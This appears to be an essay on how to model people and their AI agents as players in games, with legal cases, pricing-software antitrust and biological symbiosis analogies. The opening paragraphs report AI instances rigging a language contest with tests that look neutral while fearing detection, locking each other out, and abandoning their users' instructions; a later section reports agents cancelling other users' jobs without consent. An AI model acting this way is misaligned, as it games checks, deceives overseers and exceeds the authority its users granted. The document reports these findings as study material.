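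Anthropic ran the conflict 120 times with each model, and how it ended depended on the model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one instance had locked the others out. Most runs with the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. The three instances in every run had identical weights, so shared weights can't explain why some trios made peace and others didn't.

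In several runs, the Mythos 5 instances held a contest to see which language gave the fastest program. The instance working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and it worried about being caught. When Rust won, the other two accepted the result and handed over the project, although this meant abandoning their own users' instructions.

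## People and the AI agents that act for them

In Anthropic's experiment, three copies of a model settled their conflict with a contest, and two of them handed over the project against their own users' instructions. A modeller who treated each user and their AI agent as a single player would not have predicted this. There are three basic ways to model a person with an AI agent, and the best choice depends on the situation.

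### Three models of the same pair

In the earlier example of the woman whose AI agent books her a flight, suppose a direct flight costs $300 and one with a tight connection costs $260. She would pay up to $60 to avoid the connection, so she would choose the direct flight herself. But the developer trained the agent on the ratings users give right after booking, and low prices get good ratings.

In the first model, the woman is the only player. She decides which agent to use and what to tell it. The agent is part of her strategy, a rule that turns whatever it finds into a booking. If she knows how it tends to choose, she will use a different agent or tell this one to avoid tight connections, and she will get the direct flight.

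In the second model, the woman and her AI agent are both players. Economists call this a principal-agent problem and have mostly studied it with people, such as an owner who can't watch a manager all day. The agent's payoff is its rating, and it has information that the woman doesn't, such as which flights it passed over. It will book the cheaper flight unless she is likely to find out and give it a lower rating.

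In the third model, the person and the agent form one composite player. They share a goal, and each makes some of the choices. The agent books the direct flight because that is best for the pair.

| Model | Goals | Information | Control | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person is the only player | Only the person's goals count | The agent may learn more than she does, but she can foresee how it will respond | She chooses the agent and its instructions | The agent keeps doing things she couldn't have foreseen |
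| Both are players | Each has its own | Each may know things the other doesn't | The agent decides within limits she sets | Changing the agent's rewards, or its chance of getting caught, doesn't change what it does |
| The pair is one player | They share one payoff | They pool it, or the model states who knows what | Both make choices for the pair | One undoes what the other did, or holds back something the other needs |

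The first model is hard to refute, because a modeller can describe any behaviour as a rule. It stops being useful when the simplest accurate description of the rule is that the agent seeks high ratings.

The second model works only if the agent has a fairly stable payoff, and the evidence that AI agents do is mixed. Hadfield and Koh's *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) cites one study in which language models made choices consistent with maximising expected utility, and another that questions whether their preferences are stable. It also compares training rewards to an employment contract. Neither can cover every situation, so even if an AI agent is optimising something, nobody can be sure what. The principal in this comparison is the developer who sets the rewards, not the user, so the flight example may need a third player.

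One test of the third model is whether the pair's choices are consistent. The philosopher Nicholas Shea, in *Representation and Agency*, argues that an agent needs ways to stop its goals from undermining each other. Suppose the AI agent pays $40 extra for a flight that saves an hour, and the woman then takes a bus that is $20 cheaper than a taxi but an hour slower. Together they have spent an extra $20 and saved no time. Shea points out that people are often inconsistent like this, so one case proves little. But if it happens regularly, a single payoff doesn't describe the pair well.

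### Choosing which agent to send

People choose their agents before the agents meet, and the best choice can depend on what others choose. Madmon and Tennenholtz call this the agent design game in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*. The players are the principals, and a strategy is a choice of agent, including its model, instructions and tools. Each principal's payoff is what they can expect on average when the chosen agents interact. This is the first of the three models, with two or more people.

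In their main example, two parties use AI agents to negotiate a contract. Stronger models make the deal more valuable but cost more. Player 2 can also add a tool that looks up market prices, which gives player 2 a larger share. Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Player 1: strong model | Player 1: cheap model |
|---|---|---|
| Player 2: strong model | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| Player 2: cheap model | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
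| Player 2: strong model and tool | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| Player 2: cheap model and tool | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

Player 1 does better with the cheap model in every row, and player 2 does best with the cheap model and the tool in both columns. These choices are therefore the only equilibrium, and they give each player 3.90. Both would do better if they used strong models and no tool, although player 1 would gain only 0.01.

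If the platform where they negotiate bans the tool, both still choose cheap models, and the total rises to 8.47, the highest in the table. Player 1 gains 0.72 from the ban and player 2 loses 0.05. A single owner of both businesses who wanted the highest total would leave out the tool without a ban. Two separate owners could get the same result if player 1 paid player 2 to leave out the tool. If the payoffs are in money, any payment between 0.05 and 0.72 makes both better off, provided player 1 can check that the tool is gone.

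Principals who send software also have options that people negotiating in person lack. Hadfield and Koh mention that AI agents might be able to read each other's source code, an idea Tennenholtz worked out in 2004. Suppose two principals each submit a program to play Osborne's prisoner's dilemma, and each program can read the other. A program could stay quiet if the other is identical to it and fink otherwise. If both principals submit this program, each gets 2. A principal who submits anything else faces a program that finks, and gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium even though the game is played only once and each principal is selfish.

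A principal can also gain by giving an agent preferences that differ from their own. Hadfield and Koh describe a game in which people first choose their agents' preferences and the agents then bargain. Suppose two people have $10 to divide, and each sends either a flexible agent or a tough one that refuses anything below $7. Two flexible agents split the money equally, a tough agent gets $7 from a flexible one, and two tough agents reach no deal. Each person does better with a tough agent if the other sends a flexible one, but if both send tough agents, they get nothing. Hadfield and Koh worry about this kind of "race to the bottom".

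The example also complicates the search for evidence. A tough agent that turns down $3 has refused money its principal would have liked, but it isn't disloyal, because the principal chose it to refuse such offers. To tell whether an agent is disloyal, a modeller has to look at both how the principal chose it and what it did.

The agent design game can also model disloyal agents, since the principals' payoffs can include the harm disloyalty does them. But the principals need a reasonable idea of what will happen when the agents interact, which they may not have if the agents are new and nobody has observed them together.

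### Purposes imposed from outside

Some philosophers think there is a deeper reason to treat an AI agent as an instrument of its principal. Shea (2026) argues as follows in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*.

1. Living things and AI agents both have purposes, unlike rocks and glaciers.
2. Living things have purposes of their own, which arise in nature together with goal-directed behaviour.
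3. Nothing like this happens in current AI systems, which act for purposes that someone else imposed on them. This is true even when they pursue goals that nobody intended.
4. There is therefore a fundamental difference between the two kinds of agent.

Shea doesn't think a system needs living tissue to have purposes of its own. He thinks AI systems could develop them, and he sees "tiny hints" of this already. But in his view, people can choose to make AI systems more powerful as tools without giving them purposes of their own.

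Even if Shea is right, that doesn't rule out AI agents as players. By definition, a player needs choices and a payoff that ranks the outcomes, but the payoff can come from anywhere. Ross allows an agent's dispositions to come from natural, cultural or market selection. A company gets its initial purposes from its founders, and game theorists routinely treat companies as players. If the flight agent books whatever will get the best rating, a model that uses the rating as the agent's payoff will predict its bookings, no matter who introduced the ratings.

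The third premise also allows an AI agent with no purpose of its own to work against its user, because Shea counts even unintended goals as externally imposed.

The argument does affect two other modelling choices. If an AI agent's purposes come from outside, someone may be able to change them, so a model that covers several years probably needs to include the developer as a player. The argument may also affect whose payoffs to add up when judging whether an outcome is good. A high rating for the flight agent doesn't obviously benefit the agent. In the contract example, the total of 8.47 includes only the two principals' payoffs.

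### One agent for everyone, or one each

The choice between one agent and several has practical consequences when people share something scarce. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a coordinator, a single AI agent that serves everybody, with teams in which each person has their own agent. The study used 77 scenarios in four environments and tested up to five models in each: Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, two versions of GPT-5.6, and Qwen3.8-max.

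In the first environment, 4 to 16 researchers each ask an agent to run jobs overnight on a shared budget of tokens. In one scenario, four researchers have 92 jobs that need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million. The researchers mention their deadlines and what will happen if a job isn't finished, and the agents have to work out which jobs matter most. In the second environment, developers' agents compete to get code into a release before a cutoff.

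The third is a fully booked clinic that urgent patients call during the morning. To fit one in, an agent has to move a routine patient and find that patient another appointment. The table shows the results for the two Claude models when the agents in a team could send each other messages.

| Environment | Measure | Teams (Opus 5, Sonnet 5) | Coordinator (Opus 5, Sonnet 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget | Share of the best possible value | 30%, 12% | 64%, 32% |
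| Software release | Share of the best possible value | 81%, 78% | 92%, 93% |
| Clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and routine patient rebooked | 70.5%, 65.3% | 84.3%, 74.2% |

Competition between selfish players doesn't explain behaviour under the shared budget well. Among Sonnet 5's agents, the share that ever did anything fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. An agent trying to get as much as possible for its own user would be unlikely to do nothing all night. The GPT and Qwen agents were more aggressive, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5's agents never did. Runs with such interference usually had higher scores than other runs of the same scenario, so interference that helped the group could still annoy a user whose job disappeared.

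In the fourth environment, agents arrange a group meal, a restaurant booking or a trip, and one person has a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator met the request about twice as often as the teams did. Somebody had nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but it had reached that agent's context before the order went through in only 47 to 67 per cent of cases. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases and blocked the checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73 per cent of Opus 5's runs met the request, compared with 46 per cent in a plain rerun. In game-theoretic terms, they changed what the agent knew at its decision point without changing the players or their goals.

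Better instructions also raised success rates substantially. In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told every agent not to send urgent patients elsewhere, to act on relevant information from other callers, and to finish the booking before ending the call. Success rose to 95.3 per cent for Opus 5 and 91.8 per cent for Sonnet 5, well above the coordinators' rates. For the software release, teams that knew the release manager's priorities and had a lead to say which change to drop reached 97 per cent with both models, though with only five runs per scenario.

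These results count against the view that separate agents inevitably do worse. A coordinator has all the requests in one place, makes all the choices, and can hardly overlook that it works for everyone. Instructions, a team lead or a better checkout can give a team some of this without merging the agents. In the clinic, though, the teams were well instructed, and Paliskara and colleagues don't describe the coordinators as getting the same instructions, so the comparison doesn't show that teams would win if both did.

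The group's score also doesn't show which choice is best for each user. A researcher with unimportant jobs might get more tokens with her own agent than with a coordinator that puts those jobs last. If enough people reason this way, they will all send their own agents and end up with the team's result. That would be an agent design game, but the experimenters assigned the agents instead of letting anyone choose.

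### Who answers for what an agent does

A modeller can leave an AI agent off the list of players, but if it harms somebody, courts still have to decide who pays. Agency law, the body of rules for people who act on behalf of others, is the natural place to look. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes the standard American definition, in which one person agrees that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents. This definition assumes that both are persons, but an AI agent is not a legal person, so it can't consent in the required sense or pay damages out of its own money.

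Kolt thinks agency law is still useful for finding the right questions. Suppose a user gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. Under agency law, we would ask which methods the user has authorised, what the agent must report, and whether it may pass work on to other agents. The answers are harder to enforce than with a human agent. Kolt argues that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and penalties might not work on systems that act very fast, on a large scale, and for reasons people can't interpret. He calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to support visibility and liability.

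Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when an AI system causes harm and nobody fully meets the usual conditions for blame. The user didn't know what the system would do, the developer couldn't foresee the situation, and people can't sensibly blame the system itself. Critics reply that somebody usually chose to use a system they couldn't predict, and that this choice can itself be careless.

The law can close the financial part of the gap by making someone pay whether or not they were at fault, but the result depends on who has to pay. Suppose an AI agent has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a stranger to lose $200,000, and a $10,000 test would prevent this. The expected loss is $20,000, so the test is worth doing. A developer who has to cover the whole loss will pay for the test. If the developer, the company that deploys the agent and the user each have to cover a third, each expects to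 lose about $6,700, and none of them will pay for the test alone. They could share its cost by contract, but they would have to know about each other and reach an agreement.

Another option is to make the AI agent itself liable. This would not require lawmakers to decide whether the agent is a person, because legal personhood is a bundle of rights and duties that they can assign separately. Admiralty courts, for example, let people bring a claim against a ship without giving the ship a person's rights. A law could similarly require an AI agent to have a fund that victims can sue, without giving the agent any other rights or deciding whether it is conscious. Victims would need to know which fund belongs to which agent, which is hard if the agent runs as many instances.

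A fund would compensate victims, but it would make the agent more careful only if losing money changes what the agent does. Evidence of such a change would also support treating the agent as a player. If the agent doesn't respond, the fund can still influence the people who have to refill it. If those people can walk away and start again with a new agent, the fund may not influence anyone.

### When separate firms count as one

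Courts applying competition law have had to decide when several bodies count as one, because the answer can determine whether they broke the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. An agreement needs at least two parties, so a single firm can't violate Section 1 on its own.

In Copperweld v. Independence Tube (1984), the Supreme Court held that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary can't conspire with each other under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, because they have a common interest and the parent can take full control at any time. A game theorist might still model them as two players, as they might with the rival divisions of a merged firm.

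American Needle v. National Football League (2010) went the other way. The league's 32 teams licensed their logos through one jointly owned company, which gave a single manufacturer the exclusive right to make hats with team logos. American Needle, a hat maker that had lost its licence, sued, and the teams argued that they were one entity when licensing their logos. The Court unanimously disagreed. Each team is a separately owned business with its own profits, and the teams compete for fans, players and merchandise sales. The Court looked at whether the arrangement brought together independent centres of decision-making, and didn't treat the joint company as decisive. A court may therefore examine whether a particular agreement between the teams is reasonable, but not every joint decision is illegal, since the teams have to cooperate to play matches at all.

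The legal test resembles the conditions for treating several deciders as one player. It depends on who controls the decisions and whether the interests behind them are separate. But counting as one player is an advantage in this part of the law, so firms have a reason to describe themselves that way.

### Landlords who share pricing software

Pricing software makes the test harder to apply, because firms can coordinate their prices without owning a joint company. Suppose two landlords each have 20 similar apartments and no costs. If one charges p hundred dollars a month and the other charges r hundred, the first rents out 24 − 2p + r apartments. The outcome depends on who sets the rents.

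| | Rent | Apartments let by each | Monthly income of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, each maximising its own income | $800 | 16 | $12,800 |
| One player, maximising the total | $1,200 | 12 | $14,400 |

If both landlords receive a recommendation of $1,200, either could earn more by ignoring it. A landlord who charges $900 while the other stays at $1,200 lets 18 apartments and earns $16,200. So the recommendation alone doesn't turn the landlords into one player. It produces the higher rent only if they usually accept it, whether because they promised to, because the default setting is awkward to change, or because each expects the other to respond to a rent cut by cutting its own rent.

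The main real case concerns RealPage, which sells software for setting rents. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) alleges that RealPage made separate agreements with competing landlords and used each landlord's confidential data, such as signed leases and expected vacancies, to recommend rents to its competitors. It also alleges that the landlords knew the software would align their prices, and that some of the software's rules tended to push rents up.

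RealPage and the government agreed to settle in November 2025. According to Rico (2025), RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing. With narrow exceptions, the software can no longer use competitors' confidential data to recommend rents. RealPage can train its models only on confidential data that is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from active leases. RealPage must let landlords reject recommendations, and a landlord who wants to accept them automatically has to choose the settings individually.

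A related settlement groups pricing decisions by owner, even when the same manager and software handle all of them. Willow Bridge manages apartments for many owners and has its own pricing software, so it might recommend rents for competing buildings. The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) would bar it from pooling confidential data across buildings with different owners. Buildings count as having the same owner if the same person or company owns or controls them, directly or indirectly.

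A federal judge approved RealPage's settlement with the government in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). In a separate class action by renters, a court in Tennessee has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The defendants deny wrongdoing, and the court hasn't decided who is right, according to the official settlement website (Angeion Group, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*). The settlements therefore leave open whether using the software amounted to an illegal agreement.

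Other cases might answer that question. In October 2026 a judge refused to dismiss Oregon's lawsuit, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Court Sides with Attorney General Rayfield, Allows RealPage Rent-Pricing Case to Move* (2026). A judge has cancelled the March 2027 date for the District of Columbia's jury trial, as Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports. A federal judge has also blocked, for now, a New York law banning landlords from using such software to set rents. The judge found RealPage "marginally" likely to succeed in arguing that the law restricts free speech, according to Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*.

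Keeping the owners' data apart may not be enough to bring the rent in the example back to $800. Hadfield and Koh cite laboratory and market studies in which pricing algorithms running independently set prices above the competitive level. They also suggest that a seller of AI agents could cause collusion through the "backdoor" by selling agents that are good at keeping prices high. If two landlords buy such agents separately and never communicate, their tenants may still pay $1,200, as they would if there were one landlord. Section 1 would apply only if a court found an agreement, and it isn't clear who would have made it.

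## Symbiosis, and games in which the number of players changes

When courts decide whether two firms count as one, they look for separate interests behind the firms' decisions. Biologists face a similar problem with a plant, a beehive, or a cow and the microbes in its gut. They have a common measure of interests, the number of descendants something leaves.

### Players that don't choose

In evolutionary game theory, which grew out of a 1973 paper by John Maynard Smith and George Price, payoff is reproductive success. A strategy is a trait, such as whether a tumour cell makes a growth factor that its neighbours can also use. *The role of evolutionary game theory in spatial and non-spatial models* warns that this vocabulary is misleading because it suggests sentient beings with conscious goals. Game theory is relevant to cells whenever they affect each other's reproduction.

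Suppose the cells in a large population meet at random and play Osborne's prisoner's dilemma, where each point means one more offspring. If a fraction x of them cooperate, a cooperator earns 2x on average and a defector earns 3x + (1 − x) = 1 + 2x. Defectors average one more offspring than cooperators, so they take over, even though no cell chooses its strategy. Each cell keeps the strategy it was born with, and alternatives arise by mutation. A player in this kind of game needs traits that can vary and a way to pass them on.

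### Two players in one plant

Most flowering plants make both seeds and pollen, and the genes in their cell nuclei reach the next generation through both. Mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, have a few genes of their own and are normally passed on only through seeds. Some mitochondrial genes stop the plant from making pollen, a condition biologists call cytoplasmic male sterility. Suppose making no pollen saves enough energy for the plant to make 12 seeds instead of 10.

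| | Seeds the plant makes | Seeds its pollen fathers | Seeds that get a given mitochondrial gene | Seeds that get a given copy of a nuclear gene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant with pollen | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Plant without pollen | 12 | 0 | 12 | 6 |

A given copy of a nuclear gene goes into half the seeds the plant makes and half the seeds its pollen fathers, so losing the pollen hurts the nuclear gene but helps the mitochondrial one. While plants without pollen are rare, a mitochondrial gene that stops pollen will spread if the plant makes even one extra seed, but a nuclear gene with the same effect would spread only if the plant made more than 20 seeds. In many species, nuclear genes called restorers have evolved that switch pollen production back on. Restorers are favoured even more as plants without pollen become common, because each remaining pollen producer then fathers more seeds.

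The plant can be counted as one player in a game against the caterpillars that eat it, because both sets of genes do better if the plant survives, but it counts as two players in a game about pollen.

David Queller and Joan Strassmann proposed in *Beyond society* (2009) that biologists should judge whether something is an organism by how much its parts cooperate and how much they conflict. An organism's parts cooperate a lot and conflict very little. Biologists need both measures. The dandelions in a field may hardly interfere with each other, but they don't do anything together either. The cells of the plant without pollen cooperate in nearly everything, but there is still one serious conflict among its genes. Both cooperation and conflict are matters of degree, so biologists can use them to rank candidates without deciding exactly where organisms begin.

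### When a group maximises its own fitness

A modeller who treats a beehive as one player assumes that it behaves as if it were maximising something. Andy Gardner and Alan Grafen worked out when natural selection justifies this assumption in *Capturing the superorganism* (2009). They started from an equation by George Price that divides the effect of selection on a trait into two parts:

average fitness × change in the average trait = covariance between groups + average covariance within groups.

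The first term on the right is positive if groups with more of the trait leave more offspring. The second is positive if members with more of the trait leave more offspring than others in their group. If the second term is always zero, a trait can spread only by making whole groups more successful. Selection will then produce groups that look designed to maximise their own fitness.

Suppose animals live in groups of four. A helper gives up one offspring of its own, and its help adds three to the group, shared equally among all four members. The group has a net gain of two offspring. But a lone helper gets back only 3/4 of an offspring for the one it gave up, a net loss of 1/4, while each of the others gains 3/4 without giving up any. Helping therefore disappears, although it is good for the group.

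Gardner and Grafen found two cases in which this problem goes away:

- **Clonal groups.** All four members have the same genes, so either all of them help or none do. If they all help, each gains 3 − 1 = 2 offspring. There are no genetic differences inside the group for selection to act on.
- **Fully policed groups.** The members differ, but something ensures that they all reproduce equally. A lone helper adds two offspring to the group, and each member gets half an offspring, including the helper. Helping now pays.

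Nuclear genes come close to the policed case, since each copy normally has an even chance of getting into a seed, whatever it does. Honeybees come fairly close too. Workers can lay unfertilised eggs, which would develop into males, but other workers eat almost all of them. The queen mates with many males, so most workers are half-sisters. A worker shares on average 1/4 of her genes with the queen's sons but only 1/8 with a half-sister's sons, so more of her genes are passed on if she eats the half-sister's eggs and the colony raises the queen's sons instead.

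Ordinary families don't meet the condition, although relatives often help each other. Suppose an animal can give up two offspring so that its full siblings have three more in total. The group gains one offspring, but only half of the siblings carry a rare gene for helping, so the gene gains 1.5 copies for every 2 it loses and dies out. If the siblings had five more, the gene would gain 2.5 copies for every 2 it loses and spread. Members of a group can therefore help each other a lot without the group being a player that maximises its own fitness.

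Samir Okasha and Cédric Paternotte re-examined the argument in 2012. They describe it as fully supporting group adaptation only for clonal groups, with weaker support for policed ones. They also show that the answer depends on how one defines the link between selection and maximisation. The result is about what selection tends to produce, so it doesn't show that copies of an AI model share a goal, even though the copies are as alike as the cells of a clone.

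### A host and its microbes

A host and the microbes that live in and on it form a holobiont. A cow and its stomach microbes are one example, since the cow can't digest grass without them. Ilana Zilber-Rosenberg and Eugene Rosenberg argued in 2008 that selection acts on the holobiont as a unit. They called its combined genes the hologenome, which they said can change much faster than the host's own genes because microbes can multiply, die out or arrive from elsewhere within the host's lifetime. Supporters also point out that closely related animals often have similar microbes, and that animals raised without microbes tend to develop badly.

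Nancy Moran and Daniel Sloan replied in *The Hologenome Concept: Helpful or Hollow?* (2015) that neither observation shows that the host and its microbes evolved as a unit. Related animals have similar guts and diets, so they may pick up similar microbes from their surroundings. An animal may do badly without microbes just because its ancestors always had some and came to depend on them, even if the microbes didn't evolve to be useful.

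In *Holes in the Hologenome* (2016), Angela Douglas and John Werren focus on conflicts of interest. The microbes in one animal include helpful partners, parasites and species only passing through, and many of them can move to another host. Douglas and Werren think it is better to study them as an ecological community, in which selection may favour a microbe that harms its host.

In *Getting the Hologenome Concept Right* (2016), Kevin Theis and colleagues replied that critics had attributed too strong a claim to them. In their view, "holobiont" means a host with all its microbes, including harmful ones, and selection may act on the whole, on some of the parts, or on both. The definition is reasonable, but calling something a holobiont in this sense doesn't tell a modeller whether it is one player.

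A better guide is how the microbes get from one host to the next. Suppose a host has 10 offspring, or 12 if its bacteria make a useful vitamin. Each young host gets its bacteria from its mother with probability v, and otherwise from a common pool in the environment. Making the vitamin takes energy, so the helpful strain releases 10 per cent fewer cells into the pool. While the helpful strain is rare, a host carrying it passes it on to 12v + 9(1 − v) young hosts on average, compared with 10v + 10(1 − v) for the ordinary strain. The helpful strain therefore spreads if 2v is greater than 1 − v, which is true when v is above 1/3.

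| Share of young hosts that get their bacteria from their mother | Hosts reached by the helpful strain | Hosts reached by the ordinary strain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 10 |
| 1/3 | 10 | 10 |
| 2/3 | 11 | 10 |
| 1 | 12 | 10 |

The example assumes that each host carries only one strain. If several strains compete inside a host, those that save energy may outcompete the others before the host reproduces. Simon van Vliet and Michael Doebeli modelled selection both within and between hosts in *The role of multilevel selection in host microbiome evolution* (2019). They found that selection on holobionts can favour a trait that is costly to the microbes, but only under quite strict conditions. Transmission from parent to offspring must be stronger than transmission from elsewhere, and hosts must reproduce quickly relative to how fast their microbes change.

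Joan Roughgarden has argued that shared pools of microbes can also pass an advantage to the next generation. If healthier hosts release more microbes, the next generation is more likely to pick up the kinds that made those hosts healthy, even if no parent passes anything directly to its offspring. In the example, the helpful strain would spread even with v at zero if the vitamin let hosts support enough extra bacteria. But if another strain can live in the same healthy hosts without using resources to make the vitamin, it will do better still.

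Real symbiotic partners differ in how easily they can separate, which affects whether to model them as one player or two. Aphids have passed bacteria called *Buchnera* from mother to offspring for more than 100 million years. The bacteria supply amino acids that plant sap lacks, and neither partner can live long without the other, so a model with one player usually works. The Hawaiian bobtail squid, by contrast, hatches without its glowing bacteria and collects them from the sea. The two cooperate closely, but the bacteria can leave and the squid gets rid of strains that don't glow, so they are better modelled as two players.

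Hosts and their bacteria can still have conflicting interests even when mothers pass the bacteria to all their offspring. *Wolbachia* bacteria live in many insects and pass through eggs but not sperm, so sons don't pass them on, just as pollen doesn't pass on a plant's mitochondria. In some species, the bacteria kill male embryos, which can leave more food for their infected sisters. In 2016, Queller and Strassmann concluded that a few partnerships between animals and bacteria are organisms, but most aren't.

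### Relatives and unlike partners

Biologists distinguish two ways separate individuals have become parts of a larger one. In a fraternal transition the parts are relatives, like the cells in a body or the ants in a colony. In an egalitarian transition they are unrelated, like the host cell and the bacterium that became the mitochondrion.

*Evolutionary construction by staying together and coming together* (Tarnita, Taubes and Nowak, 2012) makes a similar distinction based on how groups form. Cells stay together when they don't separate after dividing, and come together when independent cells join. Many groups form in both ways. A pride of lions consists of sisters who stayed and males who joined, and mitochondria joined their host cell once and have stayed with it ever since.

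In one of their models, each of a cell's offspring stays attached with probability q and otherwise leaves to start a new group. A single cell produces offspring at a rate of 1, and a group of any size at a rate of a. Cells that stay together outcompete cells that always separate only if a is greater than 2/(1 − q). If half of the offspring stay, the average group has two cells, but a group has to produce more than four times as many offspring as a single cell. The requirement is this high because the production rate doesn't rise as a group grows beyond two cells. If a group of k cells produced k times as much as one cell, staying together would make no difference.

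The remaining threats to cooperation also differ. If all the cells in a group descend from one cell, the main danger is a mutation that makes some of them stop cooperating, so cooperation depends on such mutations being rare enough. Cells that come together may have different strategies from the start, so they face an ordinary evolutionary game in which cooperation needs some mechanism to protect it. But partners of different kinds can combine their abilities to do things that neither can do alone.

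In *Exploring Evolved Multicellular Life Histories in a Open-Ended Digital Evolution System*, Moreno and Ofria (2021) watched small self-copying computer programs form groups of relatives on a grid. Each program, or "cell", could keep its copies in its own group or expel them to found a new one. In all four versions of the experiment, cells evolved to share more resources with members of their group than with unrelated neighbours. They also reproduced less in the interior of a group, where a new cell would have replaced another member. In one strain, 15 per cent of cell deaths were self-destruction. But Moreno and Ofria had built in the ability to recognise group members, so the experiment shows what can evolve once that ability exists.

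### Could people and AI become one individual?

A union of people and AI systems would be egalitarian, since the partners are very unlike each other. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey argued in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023) that such a union is possible in principle.

1. Natural selection can act on anything that varies, reproduces and passes on its differences.
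2. A group doesn't have to evolve these properties by itself, because its surroundings can supply them. For example, bacteria may live in separate patches, and successful patches may seed the empty ones. The patches then vary, multiply and resemble their "parents".
3. People's use of AI could create similar conditions, if particular AI systems stayed with particular people and passed to their children.
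4. Selection could then act on the combination of a person and an AI system, as it once did on the cell and its mitochondria.

The third step is the furthest from current practice. A family's AI system would have to differ from the neighbours', perhaps because it had learned from the family over years. The children would have to inherit a copy with those differences intact. The differences would also have to affect how many children people have, and the AI system would have to spread mainly through those children.

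Companies now release the same AI model to millions of people, and children don't inherit their parents' copies, so v in the bacteria example would be close to zero. The time scales don't fit either, because Van Vliet and Doebeli's model requires hosts to reproduce quickly compared with changes in their partners. A human generation takes 25 years or more, while companies often replace their AI models within months. AI models also now spread by attracting customers, so an AI companion that kept people paying but left them with fewer children would still spread, much like the mitochondrial genes that stop a plant from making pollen.

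Other writers use "symbiosis" in a sense that doesn't require children. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, argue that artificial general intelligence may arrive through societies of agents whose collective abilities exceed those of any single model. They see this as continuing an evolutionary pattern in which the major transitions were highly social. A single agent is a temporary assembly of models, memories and tools, so it "appears singular, but is a multitude", a line Neely quotes in *Agent networks* (2026). The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?* describes a working group that explored a similar idea as an alternative to seeing AI as either a ruler or a tool.

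Bratton and colleagues locate the intelligence of such a network in its rules, procedures, precedents and feedback more than in any one agent. These rules are probably the closest thing here to genes. A company that opens a new branch may copy its procedures, AI setup and division of work between people and machines together. If branches differ and the successful ones get copied more, selection could act on the whole arrangement. But the people in a branch can still quit or move to a competitor, so such selection doesn't make them parts of one player. Neely adds that even if a person, an AI system or a mixed group can fill a role equally well, a named person still has to be accountable for the whole.

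### The slime mould that has to decide whether to exist

In all these cases, the boundary can shift over many generations but stays fixed during any one game. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (Abramsky, Banzhaf and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a player's action moves it. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single mass of cytoplasm with many nuclei. When it stretches towards food, an experimenter can cut off the leading few millimetres, creating two individuals. The smaller one can eat the food alone or rejoin the larger one first. If it rejoins, it stops existing as a separate individual, and the payoffs that guided its decision no longer apply to anyone.

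Abramsky and colleagues think this happens widely in living tissue. An early embryo may become one individual, twins or triplets. A cell with electrical connections to its neighbours can't easily "defect" and move elsewhere in the body. If it loses those connections, it may start to treat the rest of the body as its environment, as cancer cells do.

Lakshwin Shreesha, Federico Pigozzi, Adam Goldstein and Michael Levin (2025) built a model of this kind in *Extending Iterated, Spatialized Prisoners' Dilemma to Understand Multicellularity*. Simulated cells on a grid play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. They can cooperate, defect, or merge with a neighbour into a larger agent that acts as one, and a merged agent can split again. The researchers also varied how much of the past the cells could remember. They wanted to see whether larger individuals would form without being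 required to.

In the simulations, cells formed structured groups and eventually merged into a single tissue. Larger agents also scored higher than smaller ones on a measure of how much the whole explains beyond its parts. Merged cells did not always have similar tendencies to cooperate or defect, so a map of the physical connections differed from a map of behaviour. The final outcome is slightly odd in game theory, because a prisoner's dilemma needs more than one player. It also depends on the payoffs the program allows a merged agent, so it isn't direct evidence that merging benefits real cells.

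### Why Nash equilibrium fails

The test for a Nash equilibrium works only if a player who changes strategy is still there to receive a payoff. Suppose the two players in Osborne's prisoner's dilemma can also agree to merge into one player, who then keeps both suspects quiet for a total payoff of 4. The test can't be applied to player 1's choice to merge, because player 1 no longer exists after the merger and so has no payoff to compare.

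| How the modeller values merging | Value for player 1 | Better than both finking (1)? | Better than finking while the other stays quiet (3)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 no longer exists, so it gets nothing | 0 | No | No |
| Player 1 gets half of the total | 2 | Yes | No |
| Player 1 becomes the merged player and gets the total | 4 | Yes | Yes |

The definition of Nash equilibrium doesn't determine which row to use. Splitting causes the opposite problem, since the new players have no earlier payoffs to compare with. Standard economic models can handle firms entering and leaving a market because the owner of a firm that closes is still there to compare profits and losses, so a change in the number of players is not enough on its own to cause the trouble.

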